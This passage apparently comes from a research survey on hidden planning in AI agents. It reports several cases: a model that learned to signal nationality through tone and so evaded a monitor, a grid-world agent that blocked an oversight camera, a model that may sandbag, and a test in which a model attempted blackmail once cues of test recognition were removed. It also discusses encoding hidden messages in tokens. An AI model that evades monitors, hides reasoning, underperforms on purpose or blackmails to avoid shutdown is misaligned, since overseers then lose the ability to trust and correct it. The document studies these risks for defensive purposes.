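In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model earned more reward than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468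 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed the nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income".

Changing the nationality labels greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected the MONA agent's, which was close to the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent's rewriting step was supposed to remove information, but training on the final reward taught it to pass that information to the next step through text that people and a monitor could read.

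The third experiment was a grid world in which an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Agents trained over long horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. It was harder for the agent to perform well when approval was less accurate, but with a somewhat longer horizon it could still do well without blocking the camera.

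MONA's drawback is that the agent does not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that made a famous move top players first took for a blunder. They recommend MONA for future agents whose strategies people cannot evaluate, not for present systems, where they consider monitoring sufficient. That advice dates from early 2025, and their own loan experiment shows that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it.

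### A frozen module that the agent learned to exploit

Designers can try to keep a module in its role by freezing it, so that its parameters no longer change. This guarantees that the module learns nothing new from the final reward, but other modules can still learn how to use it.

Farquhar and colleagues found this when they changed how the loan agent received approval. They passed each rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker and based the agent's approval on the resulting decision, rather than on whether the application looked good. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. The frozen model had never trained on this signal, but a gloomy summary still made it more likely to reject the loan.

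In a further analysis with a frozen decision-maker, they found that ordinary training first produces a signal that needs little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that does need coordination. Freezing can therefore rule out a code that both sides have to learn, but not one that relies on how the frozen module already processes text.

The result also shows why approval in MONA must not depend on outcomes. An overseer who runs the agent's plan to the end and rewards what works is doing ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the reward is called approval.

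### Foresight that survives single-step rewards

MONA was not designed to stop an agent from looking ahead, and AlphaZero shows that a network can learn look-ahead from single-step targets. AlphaZero's policy head trains on each position separately, with no credit for later moves, but the network still learns to look ahead because a far-sighted search computes its targets. In MONA, the foresight comes from the overseer's approval. To predict this approval well, a model may need to work out what its actions lead to, and MONA's training rule does not make that computation readable.

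A lot of planning can also fit inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one step can include a long program and thousands of forward passes. In the coding task, the model could cheat within one step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also try to mislead the overseer about an action's benefits. Shorter steps make such cheating easier to catch but limit what the agent can do between checks.

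MONA also does not remove plans that a model learned before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. Suppose that a language model picked up a habit in pretraining of writing easy tests so that it can pass them later. If easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, MONA gives the model no reason to drop the habit. Developers would have to look for such habits in the pretrained model, or find an overseer who notices the difference between the tests and rewards the thorough ones more.

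## How much hidden planning an architecture allows

Training can push a module towards planning, but the module's architecture limits how much it can compute in sequence before it produces something people can read. A language model with 26 layers runs through only those layers before it writes its next token. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write something down and continue from there. This limit is the basis for the claim that one forward pass is too short for serious planning. Researchers have expressed the limit as a number that developers can calculate before they train a model.

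If a module can run only a few steps in sequence before it produces readable output, any calculation that needs more steps has to pass through that output. The module may still plan within those few steps, since Leela's network looks ahead with only 15 layers.

### Counting steps in sequence

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step in between. Counting layers would be too crude, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more in sequence than others. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. The depth of a network f is then

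Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

where C is any circuit that computes the same function as the network, P is any path from input to output in that circuit, and the length of a path is the number of gates on it. The circuit must not be vastly larger than the network. Otherwise a giant table with an entry for every possible input would count as a shallow version of almost anything.

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. The counting algorithm uses the network's own operations:

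1. Mark the values that count as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens.
2. Give each operation a depth. An operation on one or two numbers counts as 1. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.
3. From each interpretable value, trace every path through the computation until it reaches another interpretable value.
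4. Add up the depths along each path and take the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns one number into another through two layers of four units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer takes one step to multiply its four inputs by weights in parallel, two to add the results and one to replace a negative sum with zero, for a total of 4. The output takes 3 more steps, one to multiply and two to add, so the depth is at most 9. With 1,000 units in each layer, the network would do far more arithmetic, but the same count would give a depth of only 25.

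The bound is 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer language model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27B model, which has 62 layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds from a network's code in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand.

Sequential steps matter for planning because extra processors can't always replace them. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that ordinary algorithms solve in reasonable time. One is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions with uncertain results. But these conjectures concern the hardest cases as problems grow, so a shallow network could still plan well on small or easy ones.

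### Which outputs count as readable

The result depends heavily on the first step, marking what is interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given value, or considering what training optimised that value for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. Their measure, developed at the safety organisation Redwood Research, is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. An output counts as an interpretable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

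- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or vectors.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the output as a different type of data.

Without the last condition, a developer could train a network to translate a model's activations into English and back, and insert it between reasoning steps. Every intermediate state would consist of English words, but the words would only be a code for vectors. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out training that sends gradients back through the output, because this would adjust the output to suit the next step whether or not people could understand it.

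Ordinary post-training, including prompting, imitation of another model and reinforcement learning, leaves NLS depth unchanged. The model still chooses from the same tokens, and its use of them still starts from what it learned in pretraining. NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way so that developers can calculate it from a design and a training plan, before anyone knows how the text will turn out. The bound is useful only while written reasoning stays readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

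### The bound for Gemma 3 1B

Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This merges many operations into one. The tiny network above, which turns one number into another, would shrink to a single gate. They also pack two 16-bit activations into one 32-bit number and run some operations in parallel. The two groups' bounds for Gemma 3 1B, with a text of about 32,000 tokens, are therefore quite different:

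| Part of the forward pass | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input token | 19 | 0 |
| 22 layers that attend to the nearest 512 tokens | 22 × 169 = 3,718 | 22 × 73 = 1,606 |
| 4 layers that attend to the whole text | 4 × 181 = 724 | 4 × 79 = 316 |
| Producing the output | 29 | 32 |
| **Total** | **4,490** | **1,954** |

A short-range layer takes 73 steps: 45 for attention and 28 for the rest. Attention takes 10 steps to compute each token's query and key, 9 to compare them across tokens, and 2 to turn the comparisons into weights. Adding up the weighted information from 512 tokens takes 10 steps, dividing by the total weight takes 1, combining the results takes 10, and rescaling them takes 3. A layer that attends to the whole text needs 6 more steps because it adds up information from 64 times as many tokens.

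The table describes the same model twice, so a depth means little unless it is compared with others counted the same way. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each activation vector, T is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 1,976. Doubling the number of layers would double the result, while doubling the length of the vectors would add only 4 steps per layer.

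NLS depth has grown slowly across open models, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. A model that uses 16 times as many parameters is therefore about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if this trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead given models more steps by having them write longer chains of thought.

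Some differences between models are misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their measure and suggest that a better one might give less weight to steps that involve little computation.

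### DiffusionGemma and one assumption

Estimates of how much hidden planning an architecture allows can depend heavily on whether its intermediate states count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma is an example. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens it is considering there, weighted by their probabilities. People can read the tokens directly, but they can't read the vectors without further work.

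In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth with and without assuming that these intermediate states are readable. They compared the results with those for the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on, using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program and a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
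| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

DiffusionGemma does exactly the same computation in the last two rows. The largest figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the depth to about a third.

To test the assumption, Engels and colleagues kept only the eight most likely tokens in each vector, or only those with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the tokens in the vectors as the model answered 800 user prompts. The more probable tokens at each position were mostly the token that ended up there or at a neighbouring position, or a similar word. The vectors therefore seem to carry mainly guesses about the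 final text.

This is good evidence for treating the states as readable in this model, but it does not make them readable by construction. Average scores could hide rare cases where the discarded information matters. The restricted vectors also keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could carry information that the words do not. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how this model was designed and trained, and that extensive reinforcement learning on final results could make later models much more opaque.

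Sheffield and colleagues would assign DiffusionGemma a high depth regardless of these tests, because its vectors are not among the outputs that pretraining tied to human language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more lenient about blends of tokens, which they consider still interpretable in a related technique for ordinary language models, as long as training has not changed what the tokens mean. They are more cautious about the steps between readable states. If one revision reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", people can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

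### Designs that pass vectors between steps

Some latent-reasoning models replace the written chain of thought with vectors. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the network's final activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If it reasons for 1,000 steps, its depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. Ordinary models would take 30 to 40 years to deepen that much at the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues expect.

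A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Two runs through 60 layers give about the same depth as one run through 120, so the number of loops matters more than whether a model loops at all. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues cite another OpenAI statement that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

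The same reasoning applies to modular agents. MAP's modules exchange text, so its opaque depth is that of a single GPT-4 pass, however many calls it makes. LeCun's modules exchange learned vectors. The world model takes each state it predicts as input for the next step, so a 50-step plan requires 50 passes in a row, and the search may add more. An agent with an explicit planner can therefore have a much greater opaque depth than a language model without one.

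Readable output also does not limit the depth of hidden computation if information can bypass that output. The Sokoban network's moves are visible, but its activations carry over from one move to the next. With nine layers per move, the network can run up to 450 layers in sequence on a level that takes 50 moves.

### Parallel search and memorised plans

Depth limits how long a chain of reasoning can be, but not how many chains a network follows at once. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has at most three legal moves in each position, so there are at most 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to play seven moves. A circuit that scored all of them in parallel could then find the best score by comparing scores in pairs, which would take only 12 more steps. For a million candidates, it would take 20. A wide, shallow network could therefore search a great many short plans if it had learned how.

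For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models connected without readable text. This total would distinguish a single model that reasons in vectors from a swarm of such models that exchange vectors. The swarm may be no deeper, but it can do far more hidden work in parallel.

A memorised plan needs even less depth. A network could store the best move for each of the puzzle's 27 legal arrangements, find the right entry in about five steps, and play the shortest solution without looking ahead. The planning would have taken place earlier, in whatever process produced the training data or the reward. The same is true of a coding agent's habit of writing easy tests, so a bound on the network's depth doesn't limit how far ahead such behaviour was planned.

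### State carried between calls

A language model can use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, but this does not increase its opaque depth. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but it can return to the first layer only through a token that the model has written. An entire response therefore has the same opaque depth as a single pass over a text of that length.

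But the measured depth starts again from zero at every readable token. A module can carry out a long plan in many short pieces and store the intermediate results in its own text. This is how chain of thought is supposed to work, and people can follow the plan if the words mean what they seem to mean. If the words also carry a hidden message, a hidden plan can be long while the measured depth stays low. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so each token could in principle carry 18 bits of hidden information, and a 100-token note could carry 1,800. A note that has to read as normal English could carry much less, but perhaps enough to record which of several plans a module is following.

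Sheffield and colleagues also count text that passes between calls as readable, so written memories, summaries of earlier work and messages between agents don't increase NLS depth. A module that works out the same plan again at each call doesn't increase it either. They leave out the computers an agent uses, so if a module writes a search program and runs it as a tool, the search adds nothing to the module's depth, although people can at least read the program.

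Memory that stores vectors is different because a model could read a stored vector, process it further and write the result back, call after call. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no bound based on network size and text length can apply to such a system. A bound could include the number of calls, but they expect it to be too high to offer any assurance. If the scaffold cleared the memory after every ten calls, for example, the depth could be at most about ten times that of a single call.

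### What models can do without writing

Experiments in which models answer without written reasoning show how much of their available depth they use. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a task that is hard to do in parallel. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out the combined result, one of 60 possibilities. The researchers trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased this text before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer directly solved only short lists, though those with more layers solved longer ones.

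He and his colleagues also prove a general version of this result. On any task, a model whose chain of thought is replaced with filler, such as a row of dots, cannot be more accurate than the best circuits of a fixed depth. The filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but do not add sequential steps. The result applies to tasks that can grow without limit, so it does not predict how long a list has to be before a particular large model fails.

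On ordinary mathematics problems, where the limit on internal reasoning is unknown, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models had learned to rely on written reasoning, so the drop does not rule out that different training could teach the same network to do more internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty. With no written steps, a model solved about 20% of grade-school problems in languages such as French and Chinese, but showed little sign of internal reasoning on competition problems.

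Xu and colleagues' path puzzles measure planning more directly. Larger models could handle many more branches but only a few more steps. Models trained on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but GPT-4o, trained only on five-step puzzles, did better than chance on some puzzles with up to eight steps. Its layers could therefore carry out longer plans than it had learned to find from training on long puzzles. When the models failed on longer puzzles, they often chose the right branch but named a point partway along it, as if they had started tracing back from the target and run out of steps.

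So architecture isn't the only thing that keeps these models from planning further. Small networks have reached 15 steps, which also suggests that a developer cannot treat seven or eight steps as a fixed limit. Depth bounds count individual additions and comparisons, and one planning step takes many of these, though nobody has worked out how many, so a bound in the thousands does not mean thousands of planning steps.

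Measured performance is also only a lower bound on what a module can do internally. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model told to answer immediately may not show its full ability, and might even underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning can reveal more of that ability, but extensive fine-tuning may also teach the model something new. Developers would then be measuring what the network can learn, which is closer to what a depth bound limits, rather than what the module in their agent already does.

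## What interpretability can certify about a module

If a developer cannot tell from the architecture whether a module plans, they can still examine the internals of the trained network. Researchers have found good evidence this way that particular networks look ahead on particular inputs. But the developer of a modular agent usually wants to establish that a module does no planning outside the written plan, which is much harder.

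### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One well-controlled experiment can show that a network looks ahead on a given input, as Jenner and colleagues did by patching activations in the chess network Leela. That result would still hold if researchers found no look-ahead in other chess positions.

The claim that a network never plans covers every input it could receive. Gemma 3 1B's vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token prompts, and researchers can test hardly any of them. Even on a single input, a negative result is ambiguous. A probe can fail because the network stores its plan in a form that the probe can't read, and an ablation can have no effect because the same information reaches the output by another route.

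Some positive results are ambiguous too. Ma and Rui's probes could read rhyme information at a line break in some models, but patching that position did not change those models' rhymes. Even a correctly identified mechanism may not decide the output. Sandmann and colleagues showed this in Leela, whose last layer overrides some chess solutions.

A certificate is a claim about a system together with its evidence, its scope and the assumptions it rests on. To certify that a module does not plan, developers would need:

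- a definition of planning that sorts every case the same way, whoever applies it
- a set of inputs, or a probability distribution over inputs, that the claim covers
- a detector, and a measurement of how often it finds planning that is really there
- a limit on what the unexplained part of the computation could be doing

The definition alone can reverse the verdict, as the studies of rhyming couplets showed.

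### What 1,000 negative results are worth

Suppose that developers draw n inputs independently from the distribution that a module will face, and their detector finds no planning in any of them. If the module plans on a share p of inputs, and the detector finds a share s of those cases and raises no false alarms, the chance of this result is

(1 − s·p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is about 3/(s·n), the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The table gives the bound for 1,000 inputs and the number of inputs developers would need for a bound of one in a million.

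| Share of cases the detector finds | Upper bound after 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 3 million |
| Half | 0.6% | 6 million |
| One in ten | 3% | 30 million |

A rate of 0.6% per call can still add up in an agent. MAP makes about 43 calls per puzzle, so if the calls were independent, a module would plan at least once in about 23% of puzzles.

The detector's sensitivity, s, is the hardest number to get. Researchers can measure it only on cases where they know planning occurs, such as networks they have trained to plan. If a detector finds 10 of 20 such cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound for 1,000 inputs rises to about 1.1%. Planning that researchers trained into a network may also be easier to detect than planning that arose naturally.

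A detection rate is hard to interpret without a measured sensitivity. Lindsey and colleagues detected planning in about half the poems, which could mean that the model plans half the time and the tool catches every case, or that the model always plans and the tool misses half the cases.

A detector's sensitivity also varies with the kind of planning. Even among Leela's puzzles, patching worked much better on some types than on others. A detector built to find a planned word may be useless for finding a planned series of emails. If so, even many negative results from it would not put an upper bound on how often a module plans such a series.

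The inputs matter as much as the detector. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are closer to one independent sample than to a thousand. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the developers sampled from. If an attacker can choose the module's inputs, a rate of one in a thousand under normal use gives little protection, because the attacker needs to find only one input that works.

### Gaps in circuit tracing

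A sampling bound depends only on whether the module triggers the detector. Researchers could say more about the module if they could explain its whole computation. Circuit tracing attempts this for one input at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used it on the carrot couplet, and Hanna and Ameisen on "an accountant".

The method replaces part of each layer, called the MLP, with a transcoder. From the MLP's input h, the transcoder computes a list of features z, most of them zero, and from those an approximation of the MLP's output:

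z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Researchers then draw a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the later features and output tokens that it directly strengthens or weakens.

The difference between the two sides of the second formula is the reconstruction error. It is part of what the real network computes, but no labelled feature represents it. If part of a plan is in the error, researchers can read every feature in the diagram and still miss that part.

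Another gap is that Hanna and Ameisen's diagram shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Its arrows give exact effects, but only if the attention pattern (how strongly each position draws on earlier ones) and certain scaling factors stay as they were on that input. The gap matters for planning because the arrows omit the kind of influence that made Qwen3, near the end of a line, attend to earlier positions for its rhyme.

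Researchers also have to recognise which features represent a plan. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as relevant to planning if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. In their Spanish task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la", the active features responded to the English name for the answer. A search for the Spanish word alone could have missed them.

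The method also often yields nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An uninformative diagram is not evidence that planning was absent. If 1,000 sampled prompts produced 250 informative diagrams and none of them showed planning, the upper bound would be 1.2% instead of 0.3%, even with perfect detection. The bound would also apply only to prompts that produce informative diagrams, which may well be simpler than the rest.

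Even the much smaller Sokoban network has parts that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can leave part of a network unexplained if they can prove that this part can have only a small effect. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for very small networks that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The 151 networks trained for the paper were right 99.92% of the time on average.

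The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 12, 40, 7 and 41, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all of the rest on 40, so it mostly copies 41.

Gross and colleagues wanted a proved lower bound b on average performance:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is an input, M(t) is the network's output, l is the correct answer and f is the score, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A shorter proof uses the explanation to check far fewer cases, and assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes whatever value would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. For example, their explanation implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters. They can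 therefore assume the worst about order and check only lists with at most three different numbers.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Split the network into its paths, then check each path exhaustively | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of the error terms | 34.9% | About 2 million |

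The networks are equally accurate in all four rows. The proved figure falls because each shorter proof relies on worst-case assumptions about more of the network. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds. Such a proof is therefore also a strict test of an explanation, because a vague or mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound.

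"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks. Suppose each of ten components has an unexplained remainder that usually shifts the result by about 0.3 but could shift it by 1. If the remainders are independent, together they usually shift it by about 1. Without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a shift of 10. If the right answer normally leads by 5, the network is almost always right, but the proof fails because a shift of 10 could erase that lead.

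*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations obtained by other methods, and lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The original experiments used networks much smaller than the modules in an agent. The Sokoban network has about 155 times as many parameters as the networks that find the largest number, and it is still far smaller than a language model.

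A compact proof would limit the effects of hidden planning without requiring a definition of planning. If a module provably gives the right answer on at least 95.31% of inputs, it gives a wrong one on at most 4.69%, whatever planning happens inside it. But such a proof requires a formal score and a distribution of inputs, and it helps most when each input has one right answer. In the example of the 1,000 permitted plans, a score that accepted all 1,000 would not stop a module from always proposing one of the 10 that serve another goal. Developers would need a score that distinguishes those 10 from the rest, and the scaffold could use such a score to reject them.

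### Reading words that a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for the part of a language model's activations that the model can put into words, and tests whether the model also uses it to reason. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activation at one position t affects the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, t′. They then averaged the effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

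J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many contexts helps separate words the model is about to write anyway from concepts it could express if the occasion arose.

The lens can make a planned word readable. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light". The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". This was backward planning, because the planned word influenced an earlier one.

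The lens can also show intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

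The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of the activations that the lens can describe with a few words. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. Most of the features they examined outside the J-space concerned grammar and other low-level bookkeeping, so the rest of the variation does not necessarily consist of hidden plans.

The researchers also measured how much the part outside the J-space matters for reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. On these questions, most of the reasoning that affected the answer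 passed through the J-space, which the lens can read.

Other computations do not appear in the lens. Given text with a fixed line width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model thus used the count in both cases, but the count appeared in the lens only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

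This is a serious limitation for finding plans. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic. A coding agent's habit of writing easy tests might be such a behaviour, in which case the lens would show nothing unusual. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space.

The readout covers only concepts that have a single-token name, is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and lists concepts without the relations between them. A developer who saw "hall", "cheap" and "later" in the readout could not tell whether the module meant to book the hall later because it was cheap. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts, but they decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, or that any sophisticated plan would have to appear there.

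One of their safety tests shows how a reassuring sample can mislead. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email and learned that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. If we generously treat the runs as independent, though they used only six prompts, the 95% upper bound on the blackmail rate is 1.7%. But while the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that it may have recognized the test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%, which is above that bound. The removal may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test.

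Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he says there is overwhelming evidence that models keep intermediate results in some shared form. He expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses, but he also expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important.

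False positives make it more work to certify that a module does no hidden planning. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of inputs, a sample of 1,000 produces about 10 false alarms, and researchers have to check each one with a causal experiment before they can report that they found no planning.

### Whether interpretability can be relied on

Many interpretability researchers hope that an AI system has less control over what it computes than over what it says. A sophisticated deceptive system could imitate good behaviour in every test, but faking its internal states seems much harder. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time. He adds that AI is kept out of some high-stakes uses because its opacity prevents developers from fully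 setting the limits of its behaviour.

Nanda used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he objects that interpretability also fails the standard the argument sets for tests of behaviour. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, and the best tools for separating them leave errors. He also thinks that proving the absence of a deceptive mechanism would be extremely hard, and asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" No one knows how much of a model researchers might have to understand to rule one out; it could be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

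One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything deceptive in it. They would then not need to show that the unexplained part is harmless. Another participant replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they address. A further objection was that researchers might not fully understand even the part they had explained, because the exact strengths of its features could carry information that the features' labels leave out.

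Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title may suggest. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is writing about systems far more intelligent than people. He calls his view a forecast, held without great confidence, since a new method or large numbers of AI researchers could change the outlook. He has similar doubts about tests of behaviour. In an interview excerpted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he expects neither interpretability nor anything else to guarantee that a system is not being deceptive. That is compatible with the interface guarantees described earlier, which limit what a deceptive module can do but do not show that a module is honest.

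Nanda expects powerful but less extreme systems to come first, and for these he recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. The others include reading the chain of thought, editing it to make the model believe that it is not in a test, and questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies. He would probably start with the chain of thought. One reader thought that the systems that most need monitoring would probably reason in vectors and leave no chain of thought to read. If so, interpretability would matter more for designs like LeCun's, whose modules exchange vectors, than for agents that pass everything through text.

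How much a layer adds depends on how much it catches that the others miss. Suppose a monitor reading an agent's text catches 80% of harmful plans and a probe on its activations catches 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of the plans get past both. If the probe catches only plans that the monitor also catches, 20% get through and the probe adds nothing. A probe and a text monitor use different evidence, so some independence is plausible, but developers would have to test both on the same planted cases to find out how much their failures overlap.

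Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described moving away from complete explanations of a model and towards methods the team can test on measurable safety-related tasks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

A tool can be useful in this role even if its sensitivity is unknown. Suppose a readout from an agent's planner suggests that the planner is choosing a hall for a reason the written plan leaves out. If changing only the planner's internal representation of that reason makes it choose a different hall, the developers have good reason to retrain or replace the planner, even if the tool would miss many other cases.
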